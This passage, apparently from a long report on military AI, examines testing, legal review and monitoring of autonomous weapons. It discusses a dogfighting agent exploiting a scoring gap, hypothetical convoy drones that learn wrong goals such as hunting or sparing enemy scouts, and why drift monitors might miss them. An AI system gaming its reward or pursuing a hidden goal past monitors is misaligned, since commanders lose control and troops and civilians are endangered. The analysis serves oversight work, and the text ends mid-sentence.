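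The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron's agent would turn straight toward its opponent, fire its gun head-on and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally bar human pilots from facing off directly or coming within 500 feet of each other. The distance rule prevents accidents, but it also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. The tactic was effective in the simulator, where Heron's agent scored 213 kills against other AI pilots and was destroyed 16 times.

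The scoring helps to explain why. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules and the agent that came second, which they built at Lockheed Martin. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

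$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}.$$

An opponent 500 feet away therefore took damage five times as fast as one 2,500 feet away. The attacker did no damage from closer than 500 feet, so it had no scoring reason to come within 100 feet. But the published rules mention no penalty for doing so, and list only taking too much gunfire and flying below an altitude of 1,000 feet as ways to lose.

Lockheed's agent switched between three separately trained ways of flying. The engineers trained one with a reward for getting behind the opponent, a position that fighter pilots value. They left this reward out of the other two, which learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. An agent that has learned only what its engineers scored can therefore still attack head-on, because of the reward they chose.

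Heron's agent was clearly skilled, but I think the best explanation for its 100-foot passes is that it followed the contest's scoring, which left out a rule that matters to the Air Force. To check whether the agent had also learned a wrong goal, engineers could add collisions and debris to the simulation, train the agent further and see whether it still made such close passes. Even then, someone would have to decide whether the passes were a fault. The 500-foot rule exists largely to protect people in peacetime, and a commander might accept a greater risk of losing an aircraft with nobody on board.

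The tactic also depended on perfect information about both aircraft. Aviation Today (2020) notes that Heron's agent had this information, which is never available in actual combat. If two jets fly at each other at 400 knots each, they close at about 1,350 feet per second and cover the last 100 feet in less than a tenth of a second. At that speed, a small sensor error could turn a near miss into a collision.

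DARPA later flew dogfighting software in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board. The pilot could switch the software off, and so could enforce rules that the simulated contest had left out. An uncrewed aircraft would need those rules in its training or in a runtime monitor.

### Twenty trials that separate two cues

Suppose a range paints its target drones orange so crews can find the wreckage, and engineers train the convoy drone on recordings from the range. Every attacker in the recordings is orange, and every friendly aircraft is gray. The drone could learn to attack whatever threatens the convoy, or it could learn to attack whatever is orange.

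| Trial | Learned "attack threats" | Learned "attack orange" |
|---|---|---|
| Orange aircraft attacks | Shoots | Shoots |
| Gray aircraft passes by | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Gray aircraft attacks | Shoots | Holds fire |
| Orange aircraft passes by | Holds fire | Shoots |

An ordinary trial uses an orange attacker or a gray passer-by, and both rules require the same action in each case. If the drone correctly follows whichever rule it learned 95 percent of the time, the result of each trial is equally probable under both rules, so 500 of these trials leave the odds between them unchanged.

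A gray attacker or an orange passer-by separates the cues. The right response now has a probability of 0.95 if the drone learned about threats and 0.05 if it learned about orange, so each right response multiplies the odds in favor of "threats" by 19. Each wrong response divides them by 19. If the drone responds correctly in 18 of 20 such trials, the odds change by a factor of

$$\frac{19^{18}}{19^{2}} = 19^{16} \approx 3 \times 10^{20}.$$

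On these assumptions, even one or two trials would be strong evidence, but testers need more because the drone may have learned a rule that combines color and threat. If it shoots at anything orange or threatening, it will respond correctly to every gray attacker, and only the orange passers-by will reveal the error. If it shoots only at aircraft that are both orange and threatening, it will respond correctly to the orange passers-by but ignore the gray attackers. Ten trials with gray attackers and ten with orange passers-by would catch either error.

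Separating trials may look worse in a report than ordinary ones, even though only they test whether the drone is responding to the paint. After 500 ordinary trials without an error, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the drone fails in fewer than 0.6 percent of trials like those. After 20 separating trials without an error, the limit is about 14 percent.

Mishra and colleagues used the same design to check what their models had learned. They gave a biased model a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option 84 percent of the time when that was option A, and never when the same text was option B. They used one prompt, sampled 50 times in each position, but the results were enough to show that the model was responding to the letter rather than the content.

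### Guessing the competing cue

Testers can plan these trials only if someone suspects that the paint matters. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin always lay at the end of the training levels, so they knew to move it. A program office may not know which coincidences its training data contain, and withheld test data won't reveal them if they come from the same range as the training data.

Testers can list everything they are able to change, such as color, speed, direction and time of day, and set each at random, regardless of which aircraft are attacking. Nothing on the list will then reliably indicate an attacker, even if testers never suspected it as a cue. But if a safety helicopter hovers near the targets in every trial and nobody lists it, the drone could still be using the helicopter to tell where the attackers are.

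Software can take over part of the search. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a situation "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal in it can cost the agent some of its intended reward. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations that are distinguishing. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training stops once the agent's average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They prove that a wrong goal can survive training whenever

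$$\alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

For example, if one training mission in a thousand has a gray attacker or an orange passer-by, an agent that always fails those missions loses at most 0.001 from its average score. Engineers who accept any agent within 0.01 of the best score could therefore accept that one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having a second program search for training situations with the greatest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. If an agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the program moves the cheese away from the corner, and training continues until the agent follows the cheese. They prove that an agent trained almost perfectly in this way will score close to the best possible in any situation the simulator can generate. In experiments with simple grid worlds, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary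 training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

A tester could use the same search on a finished drone without naming the competing cue. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the simulator can produce distinguishing situations and that the reward is correct in them. The search will never find a gray attacker if the simulator has only orange ones. Engineers must at least let the program change the paint, though they don't need to suspect that it matters. Getting the reward right is harder. If it gives credit for every aircraft shot down, the search will treat the loss of a friendly orange aircraft as a success.

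Recordings from real operations could supply variations that engineers did not think to include. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on levels with the coin at the end, then kept learning without reward information on levels where the coin had moved. It learned to go for the coin. Unlabeled footage of real convoys might help in the same way, because it could contain gray attackers even if nobody had noticed that the ones on the range were all orange. But a program office can collect such footage only from past or ongoing wars.

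## Legal review and senior approval before fielding

Weapons also need a lawyer's approval, and the lawyer relies heavily on what testers found. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol, but only a minority are publicly known to have a standing review procedure. The treaty doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many take place or how strict they are.

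The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation under Article 36. The Pentagon has required legal reviews under its own rules since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) now requires lawyers to check that buying or modifying an autonomous weapon is consistent with all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

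### Reviewing the convoy drone

A legal review starts with a description of the weapon. For the convoy drone, this would cover its sensors, range and warhead, and the aircraft it is supposed to attack. The lawyer can have someone check the warhead against its description. But developers describe a trained network by what they meant it to do, which may not be what it learned.

The lawyer then considers how the military expects to use the weapon. Soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully, so the lawyer can't reject one just because misuse is possible. If a soldier fires a lawful rifle at a civilian, the review of the rifle was still correct, because it was the soldier who departed from the expected use. When the hunting drone leaves the convoy to chase distant aircraft, the drone itself departs from the use the lawyer approved.

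Treaties ban some weapons outright, such as lasers designed to blind, and a general rule bans weapons that cause superfluous injury. The rule of distinction requires armed forces to attack only military targets, not civilians. A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires.

A drone that attacks anything orange may shoot down a civilian aircraft, so a lawyer who knew about this fault would have grounds to reject the drone or restrict where units could fly it. But a lawyer who knew exactly what the hunting drone had learned could still correctly find it lawful. It accurately hits hostile drones, which are lawful targets, and the law of war does not require a weapon to stay with the trucks it escorts. The drone that spares enemy scouts would pass for the same reason.

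Where the law does forbid the behavior, the lawyer needs evidence of how the system behaves. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, recommends testing distinction, the rule that attackers must tell civilians from fighters, with thousands of ambiguous scenes, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He would also test planning models on proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Given a target near a school, a model should suggest a smaller munition or a different angle of attack, or advise against the strike.

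Such tests can reveal a tendency that nobody intended. Callahan describes a benchmark on which language models recommended escalation more often for the United States and Britain than for China, Russia or India. He works for Scale AI, which developed the benchmark with CSIS, so he has an interest in promoting this kind of testing.

Extra reviewers can't make up for a behavior that never occurred in testing. Suppose three reviewers each have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fault that appears in the test report, independently of one another. All three will overlook it only 0.8 percent of the time. But if there is a 30 percent chance that the tests never triggered the fault, the probability that the weapon passes despite it is

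$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.2^3 \approx 0.306.$$

A hundred more reviewers reading the same report could not bring that below 0.30. A reviewer can do better by asking what the tests left out and refusing to sign until testers have tested it.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 also requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons. It defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. Before fielding, the Vice Chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

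The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to authorize each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects an Army colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who claimed in 2021 that policy required a human in the decision. In 2026, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may describe current practice, but the 2023 directive doesn't require it. The directive also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as the official in charge of the policy told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

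Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by targeting only equipment.
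- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The convoy drone appears to qualify under the second exemption because it attacks other drones, the convoy's trucks have crews, and attacks on the convoy come quickly. If a soldier can supervise it and call off an engagement, it can reach troops without the three officials seeing it, though it still needs testing and an ordinary legal review.

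The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, not on what the weapon has learned to do. The hunting drone would therefore qualify for the exemption as a close defender of trucks, even though it leaves them. If it flew out of radio range, the soldier could no longer call it off, so it would lack the supervision that justified the exemption.

A weapon that needs senior review must meet conditions that could expose a wrong goal. Before development, officials check that the design keeps engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't do that, it must stop or get the operator's input. Officials also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether there are adequate test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for realistic tests, trained operators,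 a way to monitor changes in use, and a completed legal review. The Department of Defense also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior discovered later.

The time-and-area condition is the most useful for the hunting drone, if someone tests the drone on a long, quiet escort. The directive's definition of failure is also broad enough to help, since it covers any inability to perform "as intended or designed". But its examples include human error, coding mistakes, jamming and cyberattacks, but not a wrongly learned objective. The directive also ties its goal of minimizing failures to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or things that commanders did not intend to target. The hunting drone shoots down hostile aircraft, so its worst fault, leaving a convoy undefended, may not count as an unintended engagement.

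Reviewers must also confirm that an AI weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles, which include a requirement for traceable data and methods. They may have little evidence to go on. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each from a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so it doesn't establish how common these gaps are. But the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February.

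The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review when a military need is urgent, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply. Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this works, because the Pentagon declines to discuss the review of particular weapons, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

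### Weapons that change after approval

A legal opinion covers the weapon that the lawyer examined. If the weapon's network keeps learning in service, or engineers retrain it every month, the weapon may soon behave differently.

Lawyers could review a system again after every change or at fixed intervals. Callahan wants testing to continue throughout a system's life, using new data from operations and exercises. The 2023 directive already requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. But an enemy may modify its drones faster than testers and lawyers can finish their work, leaving troops with an outdated defense. Another review also achieves little if it uses the same tests that missed the fault.

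Alternatively, the military could forbid learning after approval. Engineers could then use a digital fingerprint to confirm that every unit has the network that testers examined. But the network would become less useful as the enemy changed its aircraft, and the directive requires tests to confirm that autonomy software can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. A ban on learning would also preserve any goal the network had acquired, so the hunting drone would keep hunting. Richard and colleagues point out that an AI agent with a memory could still change its behavior even if nobody changed its software.

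A change in behavior could itself trigger a review. If a drone that had always stayed within a kilometer of the trucks began to range farther, its unit would report it, whatever the cause. This could catch the hunting drone on its first long escort. The directive's own triggers might miss it because its software and assigned mission would be the same. But by then the drone would already have left a real convoy. Someone must also decide in advance what to record and how large a change should trigger a review. A strict limit would ground drones whenever enemy tactics changed, while a loose one could miss gradual drift.

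### The order to rewrite the directive

At a Senate hearing on May 19, 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. The Cipher Brief reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war in Iran, and gave the example of a space-based interceptor that might have 90 seconds to hit a missile. He thought risk varied between systems and expected the policy to change more often.

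On June 5 President Trump gave the Pentagon until September 3 to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives". This definition is much closer to the problem of misalignment than the 2023 directive's definition of failure. But the memorandum leaves steerability out of its list of what testing and related measures must assure, which consists of reliability, security properties and interoperability.

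Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, criticized the rewrite, questioning whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops and asking how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Others focused on what the directive should cover. The 2023 version excludes systems that are not weapons, which could leave out an AI planner that recommends targets but cannot fire at them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would subject a misaligned planner to the review even if another machine fired the shot.

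The Pentagon has sped up approval of counter-drone weapons, a category that would probably include the convoy drone. A memo Hegseth signed on September 28 calls for legal reviews of these weapons within about 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The memo also directs officials to reuse earlier approvals and test results, and to grant interim approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation.

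Moving quickly makes sense when drones are already attacking troops, and sharing reviews saves lawyers from repeating work. But if the first service to test the convoy drone never flew a quiet mission, every other service could approve it on the same incomplete record. The memo also bars repeat safety reviews of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. After engineers retrain a network, they may need new tests to find out whether the change is material.

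More autonomous weapons are likely to enter this process soon. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the new command to begin operating.

### The UN talks

International negotiations have not produced rules that would fill these gaps. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to start negotiating an agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. At a conference in Geneva that November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. The participating states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The talks took place under a weapons convention in which any of the 128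 member states can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists also blamed the United States for resisting stronger language.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, warned that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not. States could ban unpredictable weapons, but reviewers would still have to judge predictability from tests.

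## Tested weapons that misbehaved in combat

Some faults get through every test and review and first show up in war. The Patriot, a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has had several, and investigators documented some of them well. Its accidents show which faults got past testing and what it took to find them. They can't show how often an AI system learns the wrong goal, because engineers wrote the Patriot's rules by hand.

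### A clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

Once the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and examines only a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the Scud is outside the gate, the system can't track it. The prediction depends on the Scud's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer then converted to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, and the computer had only 24 bits for each number, so every tenth came out too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running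 for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths:

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}.$$

At 2,000 meters per second, the range gate was therefore in the wrong place by

$$0.3433 \times 2{,}000 \approx 687 \text{ meters}.$$

GAO reports the 687-meter shift without giving the speed used to calculate it. Elsewhere it puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 meters. Either shift is far too large, because the Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by about 137 meters, after 20 hours.

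Engineers had designed the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours and shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. After four hours, the error for a target moving at that speed would be about 9 meters. Testers who kept to the original requirement could easily have missed it.

The Army had a warning two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had recorded data from their own Patriots, which showed that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system fails at 50 percent, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the limit was

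$$8 \times \frac{50}{20} = 20 \text{ hours}.$$

Army officials didn't work this out, because they assumed that other users weren't running their batteries for eight hours at a time. They released a software correction on February 16 and later warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The correction reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

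This was a capability failure, since the system was supposed to track the Scud but miscalculated its position. The fault was known, but human error allowed it to remain dangerous.

### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On March 22, 2003, the display at a battery in Kuwait showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery, and the crew fired. The target was a British Tornado jet descending toward its base, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen aboard.

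The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a British board of inquiry, explains how the computer classified the aircraft. It used the target's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the target answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. A friendly aircraft with working IFF equipment answers such a signal automatically. In simplified form, the rule was

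$$\text{matching flight profile} + \text{no IFF reply} \Rightarrow \text{anti-radiation missile}.$$

The flight criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Because the criteria were so broad, a friendly pilot's safety could depend on IFF, and the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure, and found that the cockpit might not display some power failures. Ground crew had tested Mode 4, the encrypted mode, successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any signal during the mission. The crew could have followed procedures for returning without a working IFF, but only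 if they knew it had failed. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted alternative. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although an aircraft whose IFF had lost all power couldn't have answered in Mode 1 either.

The computer classified the Tornado, but soldiers made the decision to fire and had about a minute to make it. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognizing false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

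The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft's equipment failure than the British one did. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed procedures. The British board listed eight contributing factors, including the criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The broken transponder was a capability failure, but the jet might not have been shot down under a narrower rule.

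The Patriot's rule is the nearest of these cases to a goal failure. The computer applied the rule correctly, but the rule didn't match the Army's goal of destroying enemy missiles and sparing friendly aircraft. The imaginary convoy drone that shot down a medical helicopter with a dead transponder had the same kind of faulty specification. A tester who compared the Patriot's software with its written criteria would have passed it. Flying a friendly aircraft along a normal return route with its IFF switched off could have exposed the problem.

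Soon afterward, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, says that the battery was believed to be an enemy missile system. The board's public summary doesn't explain why the Patriot or its crew misidentified the aircraft, or why someone on the American side misidentified the battery, so this case is hard to classify.

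On April 2, two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but that the military didn't explain in its summary why the batteries misidentified the jet. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military took more than 20 months to release that summary.

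There may have been a technical fault as well. A press article reposted by the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was in a command post when Patriot screens showed ballistic missiles that weren't there. Some of the false tracks were friendly aircraft, and others matched no real object. A technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" This suggests a capability failure in the tracking system, but it doesn't prove that the same fault led to White's death.

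The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. Suppose testers had wanted to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was lower than that. If each flight carried the same independent risk, they would have needed

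$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1/20{,}500)} \approx 61{,}000$$

friendly flights without a single wrong shot. No test range could provide that many, though simulation might.

The weakness in IFF was much easier to find. Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had given the problem enough support to fix it. The exercises had revealed the weakness, but the military had failed to act on it.

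The board recommended giving operators more control, but it also judged the Patriot a substantial success at missile defense, with eight of the nine engagements clearly successful and the ninth probably so. The automation that endangered friendly pilots also helped crews stop missiles, so slowing it down could lead to more deaths in a heavier attack.

### Two cruisers that shot down the wrong aircraft

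On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending toward the ship, but data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed it climbing. Human error was the main cause, but perhaps not the only one. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the case to support its theory that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

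In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen were firing. The first jet's two crew members ejected when one missile was about to hit, and both survived. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

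The *Gettysburg*'s identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently, but the sailors on duty didn't know it was out, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets appeared as "unknown". Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes after the first report of firing, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop.

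Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes investigators' finding that the commanding officer's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group, but omits the failed equipment. Yet Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Someone who read only the summary would attribute the incident to human error alone, although a capability failure had also deprived the crew of information they needed.

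| Case | What went wrong | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Crew mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter | Mainly human error |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Clock error shifted the range gate | Capability failure, with an inadequate warning |
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad missile criteria matched an aircraft with failed IFF | Faulty specification, exposed by a capability failure |
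| F-16, 2003 | Aircraft and battery each misidentified | Unclear from the public record |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Jet classified as a missile, launch procedures violated | Human error, probably with a capability failure |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Failed IFF, poor awareness and a wrong decision to fire | Human error and capability failure |

### How investigators found the causes

Most of these investigations began with deaths or a destroyed aircraft, so it was clear that something had gone wrong. The British board had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses. The board could tell from the ejection seats that neither man had tried to get out. After Dhahran, GAO checked the Army's explanation by examining the programs for tracking and engaging targets, down to individual machine instructions.

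The Defense Science Board complained that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. Data was also limited in 1991, because the Patriot had no built-in recorder and US commanders declined to use portable ones, fearing they might shut the system down.

Now consider the convoy drone that spares enemy scouts to attract more attackers. When one of the attackers gets through and burns a truck, investigators will find the remains of an enemy weapon and have no reason to suspect the drone. Suppose convoys lose a truck on 10 percent of trips with a sound drone and 15 percent with this one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, analysts would need about

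$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

trips with each drone. They would also need to think of making the comparison, and the two sets of convoys would have to face similar enemies.

Analysts could find the problem sooner if the drone keeps logs and somebody checks them. Analysts found the Patriot's clock error in the Israeli recordings before Dhahran, without an accident to prompt the search. But they knew that the target should be in the center of the range gate, so they could recognize a shift as a fault. They could check the hunting drone's distance from the trucks in a similar way. The drone that spares scouts is harder to catch this way, because its log might show that it detected scouts and held fire, which could look like a sensible way to save ammunition.

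Because a trained network learns its goal, investigators would also have no written criteria to examine, whereas the British board could examine the Patriot's criteria and judge them too broad. Investigators could still replay a recorded mission with the trucks removed to see whether the drone flies differently, but they would only think to do so if they already suspected that the drone wasn't guarding the trucks.

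The known cases are also a biased sample, because a fault that causes no visible accident may never prompt an investigation. Other ships had the same IFF problem as the *Gettysburg*, but the Navy's broad effort to correct it came after the shootdown.

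## Monitoring and switching off a fielded system

Monitoring is supposed to find such faults before they cause an accident. The Pentagon's general commitment to it rests on five principles, that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Outside advisers recommended them in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, and the Secretary of Defense adopted them in February 2020. Digital Watch's *US Department of Defense adopts principles for ethical AI* summarizes the first two as meaning that personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use, and take steps to minimize unintended bias. "Reliable" means that each system has well-defined uses and is tested within them for as long as it is in service. "Traceable" and "governable" are the most relevant to a hidden goal.

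### What "traceable" covers

AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) states that "relevant personnel" must have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers made it and how to operate it. Methods, data sources and design documents must be "transparent and auditable".

All of this concerns how people make and use a system. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* describes the principle as applying to automated systems' decisions, but the text doesn't require anyone to be able to explain a particular decision, and it doesn't mention what a network learned. If engineers trained two convoy drones on the same data with the same reward but different random starting numbers, one might learn to guard trucks and the other to hunt drones, yet their records would be almost identical.

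An auditor can still learn something from the record, because a lack of quiet missions in training is a reason to order one.

Whoever applies the principle has to decide what "relevant" and "appropriate" mean. A program office could decide that a contractor's summary gives its staff an appropriate understanding, even though an accident investigator would need every version of the network. Sometimes the military can't get the records at all. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned article, says the Air Force told government auditors that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

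### What "governable" assumes

Engineers must design AI to fulfill its "intended functions", with "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". They must also provide a way to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

"Intended" could refer to the written requirement or to the mission. If the requirement is to shoot down 90 percent of attackers, the drone that spares enemy scouts is fulfilling its intended function.

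Read literally, "detect" means that the AI system itself can detect unintended consequences. A drone may be able to notice that its camera has failed, but the hunting drone could not detect that its goal was wrong, because it would judge its own conduct by what it had learned to do. A separate monitor or a person has to detect that kind of error.

Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center when the Pentagon adopted its AI principles, told reporters that "governable" meant having a way to disengage or deactivate systems that demonstrate unintended behavior. "Disengage" could mean breaking off one attack or handing control back to a soldier, while "deactivate" means switching the system off. Both depend on someone seeing the behavior and recognizing that it was unintended. An off switch is easier to build and inspect than a way of recognizing such behavior.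 Engineers can press the switch and see whether the drone lands, but they have no similar check for whether anyone would have known to press it.

### What a monitor responds to

Monitoring usually combines drift alarms, which compare current conditions or behavior with an earlier baseline, with logs of what happened and alerts that bring some of it to a person's attention. If something looks wrong, engineers can restore an earlier version of the software, or an operator can take control.

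Whether an alarm can reveal a wrong goal depends on what it compares. Let $x$ be a situation and $a$ the system's action. How often the two occur together is

$$P(x, a) = P(x)\,P(a \mid x),$$

where $P(x)$ is how often the situation arises and $P(a \mid x)$ is how likely the system is to respond with that action. Many drift alarms watch only $P(x)$. An alarm on $P(a \mid x)$ can detect an agent whose accumulated memories have changed its priorities. But the hunting drone's responses never change, so for that drone the alarm will stay silent.

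An input alarm might sound, although not for the right reason. Suppose the camera showed empty sky in 30 percent of training images and shows it in 90 percent on a long escort. No single image is unfamiliar. One common measure of drift, the population stability index, adds up the change across categories, with $p_i$ as the old share and $q_i$ as the new one:

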